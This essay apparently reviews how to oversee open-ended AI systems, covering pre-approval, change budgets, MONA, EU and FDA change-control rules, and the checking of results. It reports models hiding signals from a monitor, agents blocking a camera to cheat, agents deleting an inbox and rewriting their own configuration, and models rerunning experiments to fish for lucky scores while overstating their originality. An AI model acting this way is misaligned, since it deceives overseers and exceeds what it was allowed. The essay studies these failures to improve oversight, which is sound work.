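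Noise sets a minimum loss for each column of a grid, so the losses stay high even for an observer who has seen everything up to the artifact. An observer who predicts poorly would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the tester can restart the system several times from the last saved state with different random numbers and measure how much the next artifact varies. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so they can't tell how much of the variation that Opus 5.5 failed to predict was predictable. As another check, artificial life researchers run a second copy of the simulation with natural selection switched off and count only the novelty that exceeds what this copy produces.

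A forgetful observer can make a learnable system look unlearnable. Language models have this problem because they can read only a limited amount of text at once. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the archive of past tasks can outgrow what the model can read, so the model compares each new task only with the most similar earlier ones. In a grid, a forgetful observer's losses would decrease down a column at first, then increase as the history outgrew its memory. If the losses fall again when the tester supplies a short selection of relevant material, the observer caused the increase. The selection has to be good, though. When the models in *SciPredict* wrote their own background notes, their accuracy often fell.

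A short run can also hide a plateau. Someone who had studied AdA for only its first two weeks might well have judged it endlessly open-ended. Suppose the hovering process described earlier drifts back to zero much more slowly, with each value 0.995 times the previous one plus a little noise. A frozen observer's expected squared error is then about 0.095 after ten steps, compared with 0.10 for a coin-flip walk with equally small steps. A tester would need very many runs to notice the difference. After 100 steps the errors are about 0.63 and 1, and only the walk's error will keep growing without limit. The tester should therefore report only how long the run was and whether the new highs in each row were getting smaller or further apart.

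The most serious problem arises when the observer is part of the search. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) describes a generator that is rewarded according to how much another model's loss drops after brief learning from the generator's output. Because this makes learnability a target, the generator could learn to produce things that fill gaps in what that particular model has learned, but that people might find neither new nor instructive.

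*ROTATE* gives an example of how a search can exploit its objective. A partner chooses between two actions. The first earns the team 5 points whatever the agent does, so the agent's regret is zero. The second earns 1 point if the agent responds correctly and nothing otherwise, so the agent's regret can be above zero. A partner trained only to maximise regret will choose the second action, and the team will never score more than 1 point. The researchers changed the objective to reward competent partners as well, but 2 of the 30 partners in one task still did nothing.

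Testers can check whether a search has learned the quirks of its proxy observer by comparing the proxy with a second observer that plays no part in the search, preferably a group of people. The search has probably learned those quirks if each new artifact is harder for the proxy to predict but not for the people.

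## Deciding what to approve in advance and for how long

Nobody can list an open-ended system's future artifacts in advance, so an overseer can't approve them individually. The overseer can approve things that stay the same while the artifacts change, such as the search procedure, the space it may search, a property every artifact must have, the amount of change allowed between reviews, or the permitted uses of the results. Each kind of approval still requires a prediction, but usually an easier one than predicting the artifacts, and most kinds make the artifacts somewhat less novel.

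### What an overseer can approve

Approving a search procedure means approving the rules by which a system generates, tests and keeps artifacts, much as a research funder approves a way of awarding grants without knowing what the scientists will find. The overseer has to predict what sort of thing the rules tend to produce. This is hard because, as Ecoffet and colleagues explain, what the designers want, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. Approving the rewards is therefore not the same as approving the agents' goals. Evolution, for example, selected only for survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control.

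One proposal is to run a search many times under different selection pressures and environments to find settings that reliably change the broad outcome. If such settings exist, an overseer could approve a procedure based on evidence. Restricting the system to that procedure gives up little novelty unless the system needs to rewrite its own rules, since the approval would not cover the new rules.

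An overseer who approves a space has to predict that everything inside it is tolerable and that the system can't get out. This is easy for POET, whose terrain settings can't describe anything worse than a difficult obstacle course. It is much harder for a system that writes arbitrary computer programs, because that space includes malware. A system confined to an approved space can't explore anything outside it, and may eventually run out of new things to find.

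To approve a property, the overseer must either derive it from the system's rules or have a test that works on every artifact. Sheth and colleagues suggest written principles that language models could apply to new cases, but concede that these principles can't cover every unsafe behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues propose another benchmark, in which a search fills a map of many kinds of solution. The designers must steer the search to good solutions in some parts of the map without ever finding good ones in a forbidden part. The search may also miss useful artifacts near the forbidden part. For example, a chemistry system that had to stay well away from nerve agents might miss some pesticides, because the two can be chemically similar.

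Finally, an overseer can approve uses of what a system produces. A laboratory might let a system design any molecule in simulation but require a separate decision before anyone makes one. Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes and limits on real-world actions while methods of oversight improve. The overseer then has to predict whether these restrictions will hold, which depends on what the system can do but not on whether anyone can foresee its designs. The system can still produce novel designs in simulation, but it loses whatever it could have learned outside.

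Moving an agent out of simulation is itself a risk. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures to come from agents that work in simulation but behave unexpectedly in the real world. As an easy trial run, they suggest that researchers move POET's walkers into a second, more realistic physics simulation. Restricting how an artifact is used gives little protection when it is dangerous just to read, as with instructions for making a poison.

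### Budgets of change

Sheth and colleagues propose "complexity budgets", which limit how fast or how far successive artifacts may change. The coin-flip walk has a natural budget because no step is longer than 1. An overseer who approves ten steps can be certain that the walk will stay within 10 of its start. In the version whose steps grow with the square root of time, the walk can pass 10 on its sixth step. A budget should therefore limit the total distance covered between reviews as well as the number of artifacts.

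A system can remain open-ended under such a budget. The coin-flip walk is open-ended although it never takes a long step, and so is the hovering process, which stays close to one place. The definition therefore allows quite strict budgets, but the hovering process shows that the remaining novelty may not be worth much.

The harder problem is measuring change. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenClaw, an AI agent, was working on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. Losing that sentence would barely count against a budget measured in words, but it changed the agent's behaviour completely. To set a useful budget, an overseer has to understand the system well enough to know which small changes matter.

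They also suggest keeping the search within a small distance of known safe behaviours. If the list of safe behaviours is fixed, the system stays in the same region permanently. If each approved artifact joins the list, the system can travel any distance in small approved steps, which preserves far more novelty, but one mistaken approval becomes a starting point for further search. Where nobody can define safety formally, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge it, but a search can learn to exploit the model's weaknesses.

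### How long an approval lasts

Sheth and colleagues treat safety as something that changes over time. Let h(A) be the harm an artifact A does, and let M_t be what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk of an artifact at a later time T is:

R_t(A_T) = E[h(A_T) | M_t]

The artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a tolerance ε. Certification fails if an artifact looks safe now but a later one does not:

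∃ t < T < T′ : R_t(A_T) ≤ ε and R_t(A_T′) > ε

Sheth and colleagues use this formula to show that artifacts judged safe at one stage may not represent the risks of later ones. But both risks have the same subscript, t, so the observer estimates both at the same moment. The formula therefore describes an overseer who can already foresee that the risk will become too high. This is much less worrying than being taken by surprise, because the overseer can end the approval before the risk gets that high.

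Suppose the coin-flip walk does one unit of harm whenever it is more than 10 from its start, and the overseer will tolerate a 5 per cent risk. At step 0, the overseer can calculate the following.

| Step | Chance of being more than 10 away at this step | Chance of having been there at least once by this step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 40 | 8.1% | 16.1% |

The approval needs an expiry date, and the date depends on which risk matters. The risk at a single step first exceeds 5 per cent at step 27. Odd steps are riskier than the even steps next to them, because the walk can be at 11 only on an odd step and has to reach 12 on an even one. The chance of at least one crossing so far first exceeds 5 per cent at step 25. The formula covers one artifact at a time, so it gives the later date. If a single crossing does lasting damage, the approval should end after step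 24.

At the end of that period, the overseer can look at the walk and renew the approval. If the walk is back at 0, the overseer can allow another 24 steps by the same calculation. If it is at 6, the overseer can allow only six more, since the chance of a crossing is about 3 per cent within six steps and 7 per cent within seven. If it is at 10, the overseer can't allow any.

An approval can also become unsafe before it expires. At step 0, the risk for step 20 is 1.2 per cent. If the walk has reached 8 by step 16, the risk for step 20 has risen to 6.25 per cent, because four more moves in the same direction would take the walk to 12. The formula does not reflect this rise because it never updates the estimate. It also would not reveal an overseer's mistake about how the system works. An overseer who mistook the walk for the hovering process would calculate a negligible risk at every future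 step, so by the formula certification would never fail, even as the true risk approached 100 per cent. To catch either problem, an overseer has to re-estimate the risk of the same future artifact later.

With bell-shaped noise, an overseer could approve the hovering process for a very long time, because the chance that it ever goes more than 10 from zero in the next trillion steps is less than one in a billion. The approval's expiry date therefore depends on how the harm grows, not on whether the process is open-ended.

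Nobody can calculate the risk curve of a real AI system this way, but an overseer could estimate it by adapting Ecoffet and colleagues' experiment with diverging copies. The overseer would run copies of the system ahead of the original in a sandbox and note when they start to break a limit. If 59 independent copies all stay within the limit for a month, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that the risk of breaking it within a month is below 5 per cent. This works only if the sandbox resembles the real conditions and the overseer can recognise any harm a copy causes.

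### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system can't maximise safety, speed (the rate at which it produces artifacts) and novelty at once. They also make the stronger claim that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third", and they call the trade-off structural.

They assert this without proving it, drawing a triangle but giving no way to measure its three corners and no argument that rules out improving all three. Their evidence is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This shows that a fast-growing project had poor security, but not that better security would have required slower growth or less variety.

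In the coin-flip walk, the trade-off is real when the overseer approves a number of steps in advance and then looks away. The overseer can approve up to 24 steps while keeping the chance of a crossing below 5 per cent, but only 7 if each step is twice as long. If nothing else changes, the overseer has to choose between bigger steps, more steps and less risk.

If the overseer instead watches every step and prevents all damage by stopping the walk at 10, the walk still runs for 100 steps on average. This is safer than a 24-step approval, and it lets the walk run longer and become less predictable to anyone who looked only at the start. It is also no slower if the overseer can keep pace. The triangle leaves out the effort that people put into review, and more effort can improve all three of the qualities it includes. Sheth and colleagues could fairly reply that effort is limited, and that an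 overseer who can't keep pace will slow the system down. But then the trade-off depends partly on how much effort an organisation puts into oversight.

The weaker claim, that designers should decide openly how to balance the three, is good advice. Sheth and colleagues would allow more exploration in art and games than in drug discovery, where they want slower, more conservative searches.

Ecoffet and colleagues are more cautious about whether creativity and control conflict. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they share, which probably slows progress a great deal. Ecoffet and colleagues say nobody knows how to design a system of innovation that gets the most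 benefit for the least risk. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the tension can be resolved, which seems fairer than calling the problem an impossible triangle.

### Rewarding only steps the overseer can foresee

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build the overseer's foresight into training. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later rewards. A MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximises:

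r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)

Here, s is the current situation, a is the action, r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but training rewards only steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant each loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant more harshly than a Welsh one with the same finances,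 then used the tone to decide. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

Both versions received the same rewards, but under MONA the reward for a correct decision did not affect how the model learned to write the summary. So the overseer could prevent the trick without predicting it or even noticing it.

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and based the approval on the result, the hidden signals came back. The overseer can safely approve a step because it looks useful, but not because it turned out to work.

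This rules out some very good strategies. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because its value surprised people. POET's useful detours would be hard to learn for the same reason.

*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) shows how large such losses can be. Its planner can either take crude measurements or spend several steps building a better instrument, which provides no information until it is finished. If the planner's horizon is too short, it keeps taking crude measurements. For any fixed horizon, there are problems in which this is worse than the best plan by any chosen factor. MONA can avoid this if the overseer understands what the instrument is for, so its worst losses should come from steps whose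 value lies beyond the agent's short horizon and which the overseer also fails to foresee.

The overseer could get help from a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. This allows more strategies, but the predictor's interests may differ from the overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating.

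It may also be hard to replace a perfect overseer with a realistic one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. When Heath used a trained model to give the approval instead, the best agent never cheated but completed the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the new runs had at most 3,072 steps and the original ones about a million. So the experiment doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer can keep an agent both safe and useful.

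MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems and intended it for much more capable ones.

### Laws that allow for foreseen changes

Some laws already provide for approving changes in advance. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current user. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the research organisation Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance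 or changes the system's purpose.

Recital 128 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them beforehand and the conformity assessment covered them. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not alter the exception for predetermined changes. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

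The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes to a device's AI software. According to Vecchione's report on an earlier version of the guidance, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that changes covered by a plan need no new marketing application, although some other changes still do.

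Both schemes require somebody to describe a change before it happens, but the description can cover a method and its limits without predicting the result in detail. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a scanner's software every month and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. An open-ended system could fit such a plan as long as its changes stayed within the limits, but not if it gave itself a new function that nobody had assessed.

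CERRE points out that providers choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment leaves room for more changes later, but the provider has to show that all of them would be acceptable. This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose systems, because they usually have no first assessment to compare a change with. If an agent starts doing high-risk work on its own initiative, it is also unclear who has changed its purpose.

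One of CERRE's examples shows how an approval can become outdated even when the approved system does not change. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn staff when patients deteriorate afterwards. The second sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's scores. The provider of the first system releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the unchanged alarm system may work less well. An overseer who renews approvals only when the approved system changes would miss this.

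These rules also apply to changes in the system, which differ from novelty in its artifacts. A program like FunSearch could keep producing new mathematics while its language model and code stayed the same, so nobody would have modified the system. But if a system's artifacts are new versions of itself, any of them could be a substantial modification.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents already modify the files that control their behaviour. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly task to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour drifted, and nobody noticed for two weeks. OpenClaw users can also install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking.

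In this case, an approval of the original agent would have been out of date after the first night. The agent that deleted emails went wrong within a single task. A fixed expiry date works poorly for agents like these, so an approval should also end after events such as a change to the configuration file or the loss of a safety instruction.

An overseer can't estimate from such incidents how fast a typical agent drifts, because people report the agents that go wrong. To measure drift, an overseer could keep a copy of the agent as approved and regularly give the copy and the current version the same tasks. The approval would end once their behaviour differed by more than an agreed amount. The tasks would have to include situations where a safety instruction matters, since two versions might handle ordinary email identically but differ in whether they ask before deleting something.

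Ending an approval every time the agent changes would be impractical if it updates its memory all day. The overseer would have to let it change some files freely, such as notes about a user's calendar, and protect others, such as the configuration file that tells it to ask before deleting anything. But an agent can write instructions to itself in its notes, so an overseer who protects only the configuration file may miss a change that affects the agent's behavior.

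## Checking outputs that nobody predicted

An open-ended system will produce artifacts that nobody foresaw, whatever an overseer approves in advance, and somebody has to check them once they exist. Checking them can be much easier than predicting them, because recognising a good answer often takes far less work than finding one.

Suppose a system has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. It could try dividing by each prime number in turn. The first 23 primes don't divide it evenly, but the 24th, 89, does, and the result is 97. A person can check this answer with one multiplication. The difference in work grows with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by hand takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, but recovering them by trial division would take more steps than any computer could perform. Better methods can factor a number of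 that size, but they still need vastly more computation than the multiplication does.

An overseer who can't factor a number can't predict the factors a system will find, but can check them with certainty by multiplying them. The definition of open-endedness allows this because novelty and learnability concern how well an observer predicts artifacts, not how hard they are to check.

Some outputs take more work to check. Suppose the system reports instead that 8,633 has no factor between 1 and 89. One multiplication can't confirm this, so a checker has to repeat the 23 divisions or follow an argument that makes them unnecessary. Checking an example that somebody has produced is usually easier than checking that no example exists.

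### Ways of checking

| How people check | Example | Where the cost lies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Multiplying two proposed factors | Usually very low |
| Formal proof | A proof that a computer checks step by step | Writing the proof in enough detail |
| Automatic evaluator | Running a program and scoring the result | Building an evaluator that is hard to fool |
| Experiment | Building and testing a new battery | Time, materials and equipment |
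| Expert judgement | Reviewing a research paper | Specialists' time |

Testing a design by experiment can easily take longer than finding it. A system might propose a battery design in minutes. If the battery is supposed to last 1,000 cycles of charging and discharging, and each cycle takes four hours, a full test takes about 167 days. A laboratory can test many designs at once, but to get the first result sooner it needs a shortcut, such as a test that wears batteries out faster, and it has to trust that the shortcut predicts how long the battery would last in normal use.

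### Three mathematical results from 2026

AI systems have produced their most striking checkable results in mathematics. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew for the question and said that work by the AI system Claude Fable had led to the answer.

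The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first one. The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into (P, Q, R), where:

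P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A brief calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The rest of the check is arithmetic. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy is −1/2, so P is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4, and Q and R are both 0. The map therefore sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

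The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but thought that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The determinant of a map like this could contain about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. The map consists of three polynomials, and a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

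Checking the map took almost no effort. *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short piece of code that does it, and Ramos and colleagues verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle on the day of the announcement. The map settles the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open.

The unit distance problem took more work to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, for example, if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. As The Decoder explains, Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement, with a number of pairs that grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive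 number. Scientific American reports that experts had spent more effort trying to prove the conjecture than to disprove it, so the result went against what most of them expected.

Anyone could check a single arrangement by measuring the distances, but this result is about infinitely many arrangements, so the only way to check it is to follow a proof. Nine outside mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) did this and published a shortened version, which they had verified themselves, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The proof and overview take up only about four pages, and most of the rest is the mathematicians' individual reflections. The check mainly required the time of nine specialists, which is reasonable for one of the best-known problems in geometry, but we could not expect specialists to give the same attention to a system that produced a thousand lesser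 results a month.

The third result had to rule out every algorithm that multiplies matrices, or grids of numbers, faster than a certain limit. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that methods can reach 9/4, or 2.25. Several researchers soon re-proved this, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI followed with a 111-page paper proving that no method can do better.

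OpenAI also wrote a proof of the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The formal theorem covers programs that add, subtract and multiply. It does not cover programs that divide, which the paper allows, or the paper's exact bound for matrices of a given size. Maier considers the lack of division a small difference, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, algorithms can avoid division without changing the exponent.

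On 5 December, Go Check Yourself published an independent rebuild of the formal proof in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). The proof has 592 modules and 257,771 lines, too many for a person to check as carefully as a program can. Two separate checking programs accepted it, with no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Long proofs that nobody has formalised are riskier. In October, according to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts with such proofs because of a sign error.

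Rerunning a formal proof is cheap, but writing one may cost more than finding the result. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions for an earlier set of ten results would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean up to $2,000 for each problem and pointed out that nobody knows how much OpenAI spent on problems it failed to solve. A reader's comment under Cook (2026), *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, put the computing cost of one OpenAI formalisation at $1 million to $2 million. The comment gives no source and the problems were different, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that checking a result always costs less than finding it.

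### Fixed evaluators

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, avoid the effort of writing proofs by working only on problems whose solutions a program can check. In both systems, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Nobody can predict which changes the model will propose, but the evaluator applies the same fixed test to all of them.

AlphaEvolve searched for a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method uses 64, and applying Strassen's 1969 method twice uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that uses 48. *Strassen, minus one* describes how an automated checker kept only the schemes that computed the right product. The right product has 16 entries, each the sum of four simple products, so a checker can expand a proposed scheme and compare it with those 16 sums. The check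 doesn't depend on how the language model came up with the scheme.

Mathematicians also tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. The system was useful partly because it produced many results and nobody had to check them by hand.

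This arrangement is convenient for an overseer, because approving the evaluator amounts to approving a property in advance. That property doesn't become harder to test just because the programs become harder to predict.

The evaluator has to be extremely reliable, though, because a search gives it so many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly passes one bad candidate in 10,000, while only one candidate in 100,000 is good. If the search tries 100,000 candidates, about ten bad ones will pass, along with the one good one. So an evaluator that is right 99.99 per cent of the time still passes mostly bad candidates. The problem can get worse as the search goes on, because the system builds on whatever scored well, including candidates that exploit a fault in the evaluator.

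### Fooling the evaluator

Open-ended searches have often exploited faulty evaluators. A well-documented recent case comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not seen the human method, which trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

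On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the method's much slower training and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. Two runs of the same method get slightly different scores because training involves some chance. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, even a useless method's best score in ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true level.

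Owen and Bye discovered this by reviewing the submissions and reading the transcripts of the models' work. Both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

An overseer could catch this trick by running the final method several more times and averaging the new scores, without reading any transcripts, because the lucky gain would disappear. But somebody would have to think of the trick first, or at least routinely require fresh runs. The transcripts were useful because they could reveal a problem that nobody had designed a test for.

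Fresh runs also can't show whether a method is new. Both write-ups overstated their methods' originality and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest on the task, but its training data probably included the human method, and it based its solution on part of that method without mentioning it. Owen and Bye could tell partly because Astra had searched the starting code for the method's name. Someone who saw only the finished write-up might have taken the solution for an independent discovery.

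### Research that only experts can judge

Many research questions have no score to improve, so people have to judge whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiments suit it and whether the conclusions follow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work, using two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that were not public. One was about the personalities language models can adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for.

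The researchers gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had $3,000 of model usage, additional money for experiments, open web access and six days, including a one-day extension. It could not look up the answer because the papers were not online. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, scoring the one on personalities 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. In one case the agent tried a few signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called a huge leap. Showing that no signal exists, like showing that a number has no small factors, means ruling out every possibility, and the agent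 had checked only a few.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than other experts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but still consider the papers clearly poor. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them, but this honesty did not make the research good.

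The study covered only two papers because reviewing them in this depth took experts days. Ordinary peer review takes less time but is less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

AI reviewers may eventually help. The agents could send drafts to a separate copy of the model, which saw nothing else. Over about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have judged them just as well. Testing whether the AI reviewer could tell good research from bad would require giving it good papers too. The agents also used outside AI reviewing tools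 and gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

Another way to reduce the effort is to break an expert's judgement into conditions that are easier to check. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked scientists at United States national laboratories to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions that any acceptable follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 (84 per cent) failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Comparing a paper with its records is much quicker than judging its importance, and here it was enough to eliminate most of the papers. However, a paper could meet all the scientists' conditions and still be of no interest.

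### What a successful check leaves open

A check establishes only the property it tests, and somebody has to make sure that property is the right one. In the factoring example, if the overseer forgot to require that both numbers be greater than 1, the system could answer 1 × 8,633, which is correct but useless. Another reader makes this point about formal proofs in a comment under Cook's article: a proof can show that a system has met a specification, but not that the specification is what people wanted.

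This problem is easier to manage than it sounds, because a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that checking what OpenAI's formalised results mean requires reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The reader still needs to know the subject well enough to notice when a definition is slightly wrong.

Even a carefully worded statement can be true only because it applies to nothing. Go Check Yourself's audit included a theorem that every logic circuit that can detect repeated items in a list must exceed a certain size. If the formal definitions had accidentally excluded all such circuits, the theorem would have been true but meaningless, because there would have been no circuits for it to describe. The auditors therefore constructed a circuit for every relevant list size and proved that it detects repeated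 items.

An artifact can also have effects that the check doesn't cover. AlphaEvolve's scheme for 4-by-4 matrices uses 48 multiplications, but that count doesn't show how many additions it needs or how rounding errors build up. A program can sort a list correctly and also send a copy of it to a stranger. An evaluator that has to run a program to test it is exposed to such effects, so the test needs to happen where the program can do no damage.

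The unexamined effects of a proof are the other results that follow from it. The theorem about circuits follows from a step in OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the theorem advanced a question open since the 1970s, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The Lean check had confirmed the theorem that OpenAI set out to prove, but it could not show what else followed from the argument. This surprise was harmless, but a result with an unnoticed use in breaking encryption might not be.

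Finally, an overseer may have to decide whether to release a result that everyone involved believes is correct. In December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so nobody can fix them by correcting a programming error. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

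There was little doubt that the findings were sound. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calling the discovery new and valid. A pure mathematician would normally take that as a reason to publish, but here it was the reason for caution, because an attack on encryption is only useful if it works.

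The companies did not withhold every cryptographic result. Anthropic had recently published papers on another type of cryptography, based on structures called lattices, and the companies state that the new weaknesses are unrelated to that work. So the decision to withhold depended on the particular result, and a general rule about cryptography could not easily have produced it.

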